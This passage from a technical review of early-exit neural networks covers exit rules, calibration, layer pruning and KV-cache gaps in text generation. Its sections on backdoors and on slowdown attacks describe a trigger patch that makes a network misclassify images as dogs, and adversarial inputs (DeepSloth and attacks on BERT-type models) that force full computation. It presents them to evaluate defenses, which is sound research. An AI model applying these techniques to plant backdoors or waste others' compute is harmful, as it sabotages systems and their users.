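They also give a theoretical reason to expect higher accuracy. If each exit is wrong with probability $q$, then $t+1$ exits in a row are all wrong with probability $q^{t+1}$, which shrinks quickly as $t$ grows. For 12 exits with an error rate of 0.2 and a final classifier with an error rate of 0.1, their formula predicts an improvement once the patience is at least 4. But the formula assumes that the exits' errors are independent. Neighboring exits receive nearly the same vectors, so they probably share many errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The best patience was about 3 in simulations with independent errors, but 6 or 7 on real data. Zhou and colleagues attribute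 the difference to the lower accuracy of real early exits, but shared errors would also help explain it.

PABEE gave some protection against deliberately altered text. TextFooler, an automatic attack, replaces words in an input until the model misclassifies it. On sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, it reduced ALBERT's accuracy from 89.6% to 5.5%. Accuracy under attack was 9.2% with the highest-probability rule and 19.3% with PABEE. PABEE is harder to attack because an attacker has to mislead several exits at once, but the attack still succeeded on most inputs.

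### Learned rules

A designer can also train a second model to decide when to stop. In *Not All Layers of LLMs Are Necessary During Inference*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues decode each layer of a large language model with the model's own output step, then measure the probability of the top token and its lead over the second. A support vector machine, a simple statistical classifier, uses these two numbers to decide whether to stop. It is trained to recognize layers whose top token matches that of the last layer. When the full model is wrong, the classifier therefore learns to accept layers that make the same error, so the method is not designed to prevent destructive overthinking.

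Fan and colleagues' method, AdaInfer, skipped an average of 17.8% of the layers. It stopped three to five layers later than an oracle that exits at the first correct answer. They reported an accuracy loss below 1%, but their results for Llama2-13B show larger losses on several tasks. Accuracy fell from 52.90% to 48.35% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 95.90% to 92.65% on a sentiment task.

The time saved was often much smaller than the share of layers skipped. On the sentiment task, Llama2-7B used 20.6 of its 32 layers on average, about 36% fewer, but ran only 1.04 times as fast in a timed test. Llama2-13B used 43% fewer layers and ran 1.30 times as fast.

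The results for the largest model, Llama2-70B, are the most relevant to misleading prompts. Without demonstrations, AdaInfer matched or slightly exceeded the full model's accuracy while cutting computation by 10% to 50%. With demonstrations, which were correct in this experiment, the savings were similar but accuracy dropped by 1% to 25%, depending on the task. Stopping early may have lost some of what the demonstrations contributed, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

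### What designers use now

These rules appeared between about 2016 and 2025, but the newer ones have not replaced the older ones. The May 2026 version of *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) still describes a confidence threshold as the most common method. *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (2026) lists entropy thresholds, patience, learned routing and, for text generation, speculative decoding among the common choices.

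Simple rules also have a practical advantage, because deciding whether to stop uses some of the computation that early exit saves. *ExitLUT* (2026), which concerns early exit on reprogrammable chips, mentions thresholds on the highest raw score and on the gap between the top two scores, neither of which requires computing the full softmax. Raising or lowering all the scores by the same amount can change the result of the first rule, but it doesn't change softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores.

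### What a perfect rule would save

Kaya and colleagues' Shallow-Deep Network shows how far a practical stopping rule falls short of a perfect one. In their main case study, they added the six internal classifiers to a frozen VGG-16, tested it on Tiny ImageNet, and calculated what would happen if every image exited at the first classifier that labeled it correctly. Percentages in the table are shares of all test images.

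| Exit | Cost (full pass = 1) | Images leaving | Contribution to average cost | Images leaving that the full network gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 24% | 0.036 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 15% | 0.045 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 14% | 0.063 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6% | 0.036 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 8% | 0.060 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 4% | 0.036 | 1% |
| Final | 1.00 | 29% | 0.290 | 25% |

The contributions add up to about 0.57, which is the saving of 43% mentioned earlier for an oracle that knows the true labels.

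Early exit can save more computation on easier tasks. Averaged over four network designs, 95% of CIFAR-10 images did not need the full depth, compared with 81% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 69% on Tiny ImageNet. An ideal exit rule would have saved 73%, 55% and 40% of the computation, respectively.

About half of the remaining computation in the table goes to images that run through the whole network and still get a wrong label. The whole network runs on 29% of all images, made up of 4% that it labels correctly and 25% that every exit mislabels. The system could stop at exit 1 on that 25% without losing accuracy, which would reduce the average computation from 0.57 to about 0.35.

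The first six rows of the last column show the images affected by destructive overthinking, grouped by the first exit that classified them correctly. These images are 16% of the total and account for about two fifths of VGG-16's errors. The highest share of errors among the networks tested was about half.

Kaya and colleagues looked at 46 images that only the first exit classified correctly. One shows a banana that the final classifier labeled ice cream. A method that highlights influential parts of an image indicated that the first exit had used the banana's overall shape, while the final classifier had used details such as its exposed top. Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant to the label. This explanation fits the images they show, but it remains a hypothesis because they selected those images as illustrations.

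### What a confidence rule saves in practice

With a real exit rule, the savings in computation were smaller but still substantial. The results below are for VGG-16 with the highest-probability rule, when Kaya and colleagues limited average computation to 50% or 75% of the full network's. Each pair lists the accuracy for exits on a frozen network first, then the accuracy for joint training.

| Task | Original accuracy | At most 50% of cost | At most 75% of cost |
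|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 92.8% / 93.2% | 93.2% / 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 68.9% / 72.5% | 72.5% / 74.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.6% | 44.2% / 56.2% | 58.5% / 63.1% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the frozen network kept its accuracy with 25% less computation, while an oracle would use 43% less. With half the computation, it lost more than 14 percentage points of accuracy. Joint training did much better, although part of the improvement comes from the better network it produces and not from the exit rule.

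The rule recovered very little of the accuracy lost to destructive overthinking. Even with no limit on computation, early exits on the frozen VGG-16 reached at most 60.4% accuracy. This is 1.8 points above the original network, while an oracle would gain about 16. The gain was probably small because the correct internal predictions on images affected by destructive overthinking had low confidence, about 0.3 on average. A threshold low enough to accept them would also accept many wrong answers from early exits.

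Kaya and colleagues tried to make use of this disagreement between exits. Their *confusion* score adds up the distances between the final prediction and each internal one:

$$D(x) = \sum_i \lVert p_{\text{final}}(x) - p_i(x) \rVert_1,$$

where each $p$ is the list of probabilities for all labels. The distance is zero if an exit and the final classifier give the same probabilities and 2 if they put all their probability on different labels. They then rescale the scores so that the training images have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

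On VGG-16, the confusion score averaged −0.29 for correct final predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. This score was a better indicator of error than the final classifier's confidence. Only 5.5% of wrong predictions had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 24% had higher confidence than the average correct prediction.

Confusion is a warning signal, but it can't be used as an exit rule because computing it requires the final prediction, and therefore every layer. A high score doesn't show which exit was right, and an image that only the last layers can classify will also score high. The score will be low if the early exits and the final classifier all make the same mistake.

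### A backdoor that acts in the late layers

Kaya and colleagues also tested a *backdoor* attack, in which a malicious trainer teaches a network to behave normally except when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger, a small white square in the bottom right corner of the image, made VGG-16 label any CIFAR-10 image as a dog.

The network scored 92% on clean images and 12% on images with the square, 98% of which it labeled as dogs. The attack had little effect until late in the network. On images with the square, the fourth exit was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76% and the sixth 38%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, most of these images exited before the backdoor took effect, which raised accuracy from 12% to 84% and cut the share labeled as dogs from 98% to 17%. Some of that 17% will have been real dogs, since they make up a tenth of the dataset.

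This differs sharply from the 1.8 points gained on Tiny ImageNet, probably because CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so the early exits were both right and confident before the backdoor acted. On the natural errors in Tiny ImageNet, they were right but unsure. A confidence rule seems to protect against a late-acting influence only when the early layers can already solve the task confidently. It is unclear whether they can do so when the prompt contains false demonstrations.

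This was one attack on one network, and the attack method dates from 2017, before Shallow-Deep Networks existed. An attacker who expected early exits might be able to train the trigger to act in earlier layers, where this defense would not help.

### Overconfident exits

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Neural networks are often overconfident, and overconfidence at an early exit makes the system stop too soon. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) describes a case where overconfident early layers led to an exit at layer 5, the first with a confidence above the threshold of 0.75. The paper proposes measuring how accurate each exit is at each level of confidence, and stopping when this measured accuracy, rather than the raw confidence, is high enough.

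The usual way to calibrate an exit is temperature scaling, which divides its scores by a constant before the softmax. In a task with two labels, this is the same as giving the exit a different threshold. An exit whose scores differ by $d$ passes the threshold $\lambda$ when

$$|d| \geq T \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Doubling $T$ doubles the difference in scores that the exit needs. Calibration therefore makes the exits comparable with one another, but in this case it does not help any single exit to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

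Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibration is not enough because it does not account for what later exits would do. If no exit can classify an image correctly, a calibrated network has low confidence throughout and runs all its layers without benefit. In one experiment, they made the exits of a calibrated image network overconfident, which improved the balance between computation and accuracy.

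They propose training a small network at each exit to predict whether stopping there is the best decision. Stopping counts as right in two cases: when the exit's label is correct, and when neither this exit nor any later one is correct. The small network receives the five highest probabilities at the current exit, together with the probabilities of the same labels at earlier exits. For a 34-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, this produced the following accuracies at three limits on the average cost:

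| Method | 25% of cost | 50% of cost | 75% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected confidence | 48.20% | 62.44% | 65.66% |
| Calibrated confidence | 48.91% | 62.98% | 65.73% |
| Learned rule | 50.67% | 64.06% | 67.03% |

The improvement is modest, but the extra networks add only about 0.001% to the computation. When an early label is correct and the final one is wrong, this training target rewards stopping, while Fan and colleagues' rewards continuing. This difference matters for protection. The disadvantage of the new target is that a high score can mean either that the answer is likely to be right or that it is likely to be wrong whether the system stops or continues. That is acceptable when the goal is to save time, but a system meant to guard against errors should distinguish the two cases.

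### Inputs that prevent early exits

An exit rule also gives attackers a new target. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can keep a network's confidence low at every exit, so that the image passes through all the layers. The attack, which they called DeepSloth, is meant to waste the time and energy that early exit was supposed to save.

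DeepSloth's effect is measured by the drop in the *efficacy* of a network's exits, a score that is close to 1 when most inputs leave very early and 0 when none leaves before the end. DeepSloth reduced efficacy by 90–100% when the attacker knew the details of the network. A single reusable change, applied to every image, reduced it by 5–45%.

Ordinary attacks, which aim only to cause a wrong label, had no such effect in these experiments and sometimes did the reverse. One attack on the exits of a MobileNet reduced its accuracy from 87% to 3% but raised its efficacy from 0.83 to 0.93, because the exits assigned wrong labels with high confidence and the network stopped early. Early exit therefore does not protect against manipulated inputs in general, although it worked well against the backdoor.

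The delay can be large when the early layers run on a small device and the rest run in a data center. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), DeepSloth sent at least 96% of the images to the data center, which raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to about 11 on Tiny ImageNet. The survey also corrects a common misreading of the "1.5–5×" in Hong and colleagues' summary. That figure compares the added delay with the time the attacker spends on each image, not with the normal delay.

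Similar attacks work on language models with exits. Gu and colleagues describe one that slowed several BERT-type models by up to five times. They also cite a study which found that ordinary attacks on text, including TextFooler, slow down a multi-exit BERT as a side effect. The image attacks that Hong and colleagues tested did not have this side effect.

Defenses have improved since 2020, but each has a significant drawback. Hong and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from manipulated examples, gave only limited protection. According to Gu and colleagues, a later version of adversarial training for BERT lowered the average exit layer under attack from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, about the same as without an attack, but reduced accuracy on normal text by 8 to 18 percentage points. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) found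 that adversarial training was ineffective and that cleaning up the input text first, for example with a conversational model, worked better.

For images, a filter built into JPEG compression restored early exits for at least 85% of inputs, but its developers did not test it against attackers who knew about it. In a related system split between a device and the cloud, such attackers defeated all twelve simple filters tested.

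These attacks can do only limited damage when early exit is used for speed, because a forward pass can't take more computation than running all the layers and all the exits. The damage could be worse when early exit is used for protection, because a misleading prompt that also keeps confidence low at the early exits will make the system run the late layers it was meant to avoid, and it may return their wrong answer. Falling back to the zero-shot prediction would prevent this, but an attacker could then force the system to discard correct context as well.

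## What the later layers of language models contribute

An early exit skips the work of the later layers. Developers train most language models to make accurate predictions only at the last layer, so training doesn't directly push earlier layers to make accurate predictions themselves. Measurements nevertheless suggest that the late layers do different and more limited work than the early ones.

### How much each layer adds

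Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. For each layer, they divided the length of the vector that the layer adds by the length of the residual stream that it receives:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1} \rVert}.$$

This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model and drops sharply near the middle, especially for the attention sublayers. It rises again in the last few layers.

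They then measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer is adding something new, a negative value that it is erasing something already in the stream, and a positive value that it is strengthening something already there. The values are briefly positive near the start, then negative for most of the first half. They turn positive again around the middle, where the contributions shrink.

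This reading is only approximate. If a layer strengthens an old feature and adds a new one, only the strengthening will show. A contribution exactly parallel to the residual stream would only lengthen it, and the final normalization would undo that, so any direct effect of a late layer on the output must come from the part of its contribution that points in another direction.

### Skipping one layer at a time

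Csordás and colleagues tested whether the model uses what a layer adds, which the size and direction of the addition do not show. They ran a prompt once normally and once with a single layer skipped, so that the stream passed that layer unchanged. For every later layer, they measured how much its contribution changed, relative to the contribution's size in the normal run. They also measured the change in the final probabilities.

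Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it very little. Both affected the model's output by about the same amount. The late layers therefore seem to correct the same prediction largely independently of one another.

In another version of the experiment, they skipped a layer only for tokens up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. When processing later tokens, the model apparently makes little use of what its late layers computed for earlier ones.

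Csordás and colleagues report the maximum effect across all tokens and prompts, because some layers may matter only rarely. The weak effects are convincing because even the maximum was small. The strong effect on the output is harder to interpret, because it shows only that each late layer matters for at least one token across ten math problems. Many other tokens may not need that layer.

The pattern was similar in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and in two Qwen3 models. But in Qwen3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

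### Small changes that decide the answer

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines next-token probabilities. Logit-lens readings support this. At about the depth where layers stop affecting later tokens, the logit-lens predictions begin to diverge less from the model's final prediction and to share more of its top five tokens.

Later layers can matter even when they only refine the stream, because a small change to it can reverse an answer. Suppose the stream has a length of 100, and its component along the direction separating "positive" from "negative" is 1, in favor of "positive". If a late layer adds a vector of length 4 whose component along that direction is −2, the stream's component becomes −1 and the answer changes to "negative", although the added vector is only 4% as long as the stream.

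Such a change could correct a mistake or introduce one. The skipping experiments show that late layers cause these changes, but they measure only how large the changes are, not whether they improve the answer.

Across 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for width. They suspect that the extra layers mostly divide the same computation into smaller steps. They trained linear maps from the layers of a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model to those of a 14B one, the only pair they tested this way, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best.

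### How deep is "effective depth"?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to locate the change from computation to refinement in twelve models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three definitions of *effective depth*:

- the layer where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum
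- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3

The table gives each result for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K as a share of the network, with the number of layers left after that point in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 (7) | 0.82 (5) | 0.86 (4) |
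| 7B | 28 | 0.75 (7) | 0.93 (2) | 0.96 (1) |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 (15) | 0.88 (6) | 0.96 (2) |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 (17) | 0.92 (5) | 0.95 (3) |

Across all models and tasks, the transition mostly falls at 0.6 to 0.75 of the model's depth by the cosine measure, and at about 0.75 to 0.97 by the two logit-lens measures. Skipping every layer after the transition in the 32B model would save 17 layers by one measure and 3 by another. The answer is not yet final even at the later point, because an overlap of 0.3 means that on average only one or two of the top five tokens match those of the final layer.

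The definitions measure different things. The sign of the cosine describes how layers change the residual stream, and the model's leading answer may still change after the sign turns positive. The logit-lens measures are closer to what early exit needs, but they depend on a decoder that works poorly on many intermediate layers. A tuned lens would probably show agreement at earlier layers.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models underuse their depth at every size, which fits their cosine results much better than the results from their other measures. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens. For one 1.5B model, the KL measure put the transition at 0.07 of the network's depth on GSM8K, but at 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two tasks. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning showed no significant increase in effective depth over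 their counterparts.

A fourth measure gives far lower numbers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define

a measure that can be written as

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the residual streams after layers $i$ and $j$. The sum runs over all $L^2$ combinations of layers, including each layer with itself, for which the similarity is 1. The result is $L$ if the streams at different layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30.

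Those low numbers are not evidence that only one or two layers contribute. The stream is a running total, so its values at neighboring layers share most of their terms. Gahtan and colleagues prove that even if every layer added a vector unrelated to all the others, the measure would equal $2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of their sixteen models scored 20–44% below this value, largely because the layers' contributions resemble one another.

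### Early guesses and late choices

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to track how predictions change from layer to layer, and they call the pattern "guess-then-refine". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English text, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Early layers have little information about the context, so a common token is the best available guess.

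By the final layer, later layers had replaced about 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most frequent tokens, and close to 100% of those that were rarer tokens.

The layer at which the final choice first ranked top depended on the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" reached the top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. Part of this difference may come from the initial guesses. A lens that returned "the" for every prompt would be right at layer 1 whenever the final token was "the", without using any context. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks, but a lucky initial guess could stay in those ranks throughout and still count as early.

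Fact recall gave clearer evidence that some predictions need more layers than others. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. For example, "City" is much easier to predict once "New" and "York" are in the text.

On multiple-choice and classification tasks, the valid answers rose to the top ranks within about the first half of the model, and later layers determined which of them ranked first. On a sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" first on average until the last layer. A system that stopped halfway would return a valid label, but often only the default one. Tests of shallow-layer sufficiency can miss this problem if they only check whether the top answer is one of the options, or if they use mostly positive reviews.

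### Do harder inputs use more layers?

If easy inputs needed fewer layers than hard ones, an exit rule could save computation on the easy ones. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this. They summarized each layer's effect on later tokens as an importance $e_l$ and calculated a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

The score was no higher for harder math problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts. Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from three benchmarks ranging from everyday language understanding to contest mathematics.

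Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more closely in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* Their models read short family stories and had to name the relationship between two people in one word, which required combining between two and ten stated relationships. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, logit-lens accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

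The researchers also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original vector at a single token and layer. If the original answer returned, that vector still carried the information the answer depended on. In longer stories, information moved from the changed word to other tokens at earlier layers, so the models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens.

These results do not contradict each other as much as they seem to, because the measures differ in at least three ways:

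- **What counts as depth.** The depth score describes where layers influence later tokens. Gupta and Curth and colleagues record when a particular answer becomes readable. A model could run much the same process on every input and still reach a readable answer sooner on easy ones.
- **Where extra work would appear.** On longer stories, the models started combining information earlier. An average layer number would not rise in that case, and could even fall.
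- **How many tokens the measure covers.** Hu and colleagues average over whole answers. If 10 tokens in a 200-token solution needed 10 extra layers each, the average would rise by only half a layer.

The layer at which an answer becomes readable is the more relevant measure for early exit. There is good evidence that this layer varies between kinds of token, but only limited evidence that it varies with difficulty within a single task.

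Training can strengthen the tendency for answers to harder problems to appear in later layers. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, answers to harder stories appeared later in the network, most clearly in the larger models. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models with a more limited update to their attention weights kept both abilities, but their answers to harder stories did not appear later. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic processed later steps in deeper layers, but fine-tuning a 3B Llama model changed hardly anything.

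On ten-step family stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's measured accuracy fell from up to 50% at intermediate layers to 10% at the last layer. The last layer's top token was often a blank to be filled in, and Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt did not match the model's expected format. The late layers may have changed the form of the response without changing which relationship the model favored.

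### Why late layers may become weak

One explanation for the small contributions of late layers is the way most current transformers normalize their inputs. In a *pre-normalized* transformer, each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the original:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

Every sublayer thus receives an input of similar size, and before training its output also has a similar size at every depth. But the stream keeps growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this growth by assuming that each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up on average, so the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. The next layer's contribution is about $1/\sqrt{L}$ of the stream's length, which is 50% after 4 layers, 25% after 16 and 12.5% after 64.

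Training could compensate by giving late layers larger weights. But Csordás and colleagues note that most developers use weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

The stream's growth also makes late layers less sensitive to changes in the stream. Normalization keeps only the stream's direction, and a change of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. As the stream lengthens, $F$ adds less to a change, so the change passes through the layer almost unaltered. In this sense the layer approaches the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Researchers call the resulting weakness of deep layers the *curse of depth*.

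Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* by training models that differed only in their number of layers. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the best-fitting linear map raised the model's loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective | Weak | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
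| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

Twenty extra layers added only six effective ones, though predictions kept improving slightly. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the 12-layer model a score of 0.75, which would mean nine effective layers instead of twelve. A "weak" layer may still do useful work that a linear map can imitate, and a model that tolerates replacing one weak layer with a linear map may not tolerate replacing fourteen at once.

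The same architecture can be trained so that its late layers contribute more. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) began training with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers. On a reasoning task, an ordinary 1.7B model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. The model grown with the better of their two methods had the same loss on held-out text as the ordinary model, but scored 18.59% on math word problems, compared with 13.75% for the ordinary model.

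Limiting the growth of the residual stream may not be enough. Kapl and colleagues also tested a method designed to do this by scaling down each layer's normalized input according to its depth. The 1.7B model trained this way reached peak accuracy even earlier than the ordinary one and scored only 11.0% on the word problems. Muhtar and colleagues had more success with several forms of sparsity, such as activating only part of the network for each token. Together these raised the average accuracy of a 32-layer model by 4.6 points.

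The limit on useful depth may also be well above the 32 to 80 layers common in the models discussed here. In experiments for *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary pre-normalized models improved up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512.

### What happens when layers are removed

*Layer pruning* removes layers permanently, for every input. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for the block of layers whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions. They removed that block, connected the remaining layers and usually trained the model a little more to repair some of the damage.

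Removing layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until a large share of them was gone, when accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This happened with about 45–55% of layers removed for Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models of that time. These results helped spread the idea that many deep layers are unnecessary.

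In the same experiments, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily as layers were removed, even after the repair, with no range where pruning was harmless. Any amount of pruning also reduced scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. Gromov and colleagues advised against ever removing the last layer, because it usually changes the stream far more than nearby layers do.

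Later work found that removing layers did much greater damage on long reasoning tasks. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two reasoning models. After losing two layers, Qwen3-8B no longer improved when allowed to reason for longer, although its MMLU score declined only gradually. The other model, s1.1-7B, performed substantially worse after losing a single layer.

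The pruned models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least ten times. With one common pruning method, removing one layer from Qwen3-8B raised the share of looping responses from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Further training on 10,000 reasoning examples nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the original accuracy.

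Pruning harms long solutions more than multiple-choice answers partly because long solutions have more tokens where a mistake can occur. If pruning gave each token an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, a one-token answer would almost always avoid such a mistake, but only about 37% of 1,000-token solutions would.

Compounding errors cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B simple arithmetic questions and examined only the first token of the answer, before errors could compound. Removing a single layer near the middle of the model substantially lowered accuracy, so pruning had damaged the calculation itself.

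They also removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained each one on responses from its original version. Llama kept about 91% of its original performance on classification but only 63% on tasks that require generating text. Training all its weights specifically for GSM8K raised its score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still below the original 79.3%. Qwen recovered to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, and Mistral to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

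Shrestha and colleagues had limited computing power and do not claim that recovery is impossible. They also examined a Llama model with half its layers removed that was then trained on about 94 billion more tokens. After additional fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K.

Pruning results only partly predict how well early exit will work. Pruning usually removes layers from the middle or later part of a model and keeps the last one, whereas early exit skips every layer after a certain point, including the last. Pruning also removes the same layers for every token, while an exit rule can run the full model for tokens that need it. That advantage depends on the rule identifying those tokens before it exits, since one wrong digit can make the rest of a calculation wrong.

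## Stopping early while generating text

A classifier makes one prediction for each input, so stopping early affects only that prediction. A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Stopping early can therefore affect later text, both because the model may choose a different token and because it skips computation that later tokens normally use.

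### The gap in the cache

Attention at each layer needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at that layer. Language models store these in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache needs an entry for each token at each layer.

Suppose a 32-layer model processes the tokens "The", "cat" and "sat" in turn, and stops after layer 12 for "cat".

| Token | Layers run | Cache at layers 1–12 | Cache at layers 13–32 |
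|---|---|---|---|
| The | 32 | filled | filled |
| cat | 12 | filled | empty |
| sat | 32 | filled | filled, but computed without "cat" |

When "sat" reaches layer 13, it should attend to both earlier tokens, but the cache contains only "The". The system can still compute layer 13's keys and values for "cat" exactly, because they depend only on the residual stream after layer 12. The keys and values from layer 14 onward depend on layers that never ran for "cat". Exiting early saved 20 layers of computation for "cat", but every later token lacks the right information about "cat" at 19 layers.

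### Filling the gap

Designers have tried several remedies, which would treat "cat" as follows:

| Remedy | What happens above layer 12 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the state upward | Each skipped layer computes keys and values for "cat" from the stream after layer 12 | The entries are approximate |
| Computing the layers later | The system runs the skipped layers for "cat" when "sat" needs them | It saves little or no computation |
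| Masking | "sat" ignores "cat" | Later tokens lose information |
| Exits that never get deeper | "sat" and all later tokens must also stop by layer 12 | Hard tokens late in the text get too few layers |
| One exit per sequence | All tokens stop at the same layer | The hardest token sets the depth for all |

Copying takes little compute because it leaves out the skipped layers' attention and MLP computations. Computing the layers later gives exact entries, but in this example all three tokens then go through all 32 layers, as they would without early exit. Doing so can still save time because the system can run the missing layers for "cat" alongside those for "sat".

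Shen and Zou compared four of these remedies on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, at matched accuracy. With masking, the model ran more layers to make up for the missing information. Computing the skipped layers later let the model run fewer layers at first but added a lot of work afterwards. Copying was slower overall than forbidding deeper exits.

The method of copying also affects output quality. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) copied the stream upward and let each skipped layer apply its own key and value matrices. On a summarization task, this scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying the finished keys and values instead lowered the score to 23.02, apparently because each layer's queries need keys made with that layer's own matrix.

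Sharing one cache between depths can fail badly in *looped* models, even though they apply the same block of layers several times. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) tested this on existing models without retraining them. When tokens left after different numbers of loops and stored only the entries from their last loop, performance in some versions was essentially zero. In one test, running just the first two prompt tokens through four loops brought the results close to those of a fixed depth, so a few tokens can cause much of the loss.

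*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that even with a complete cache, early exit fails after only a few loops, because the current token itself has to go through the later loops.

### CALM

Schuster and colleagues at Google built CALM, a prominent early system that lets a model stop before its last layer while generating text. It used T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and only the eight-layer decoder could stop early. They trained every decoder layer to predict the next token through a shared output step, with more weight on later layers, so CALM's results do not show what an ordinary model's middle layers can do.

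They tested three measures of confidence:

- the difference between the two highest token probabilities at a layer
- the cosine similarity between the decoder's state before and after a layer, which is high when the layer changes little
- the output of a small linear classifier, trained to predict whether a layer's top token matches the last layer's

An early mistake can affect more of the text than a late one. CALM therefore lets the threshold fall as the output gets longer:

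$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N},$$

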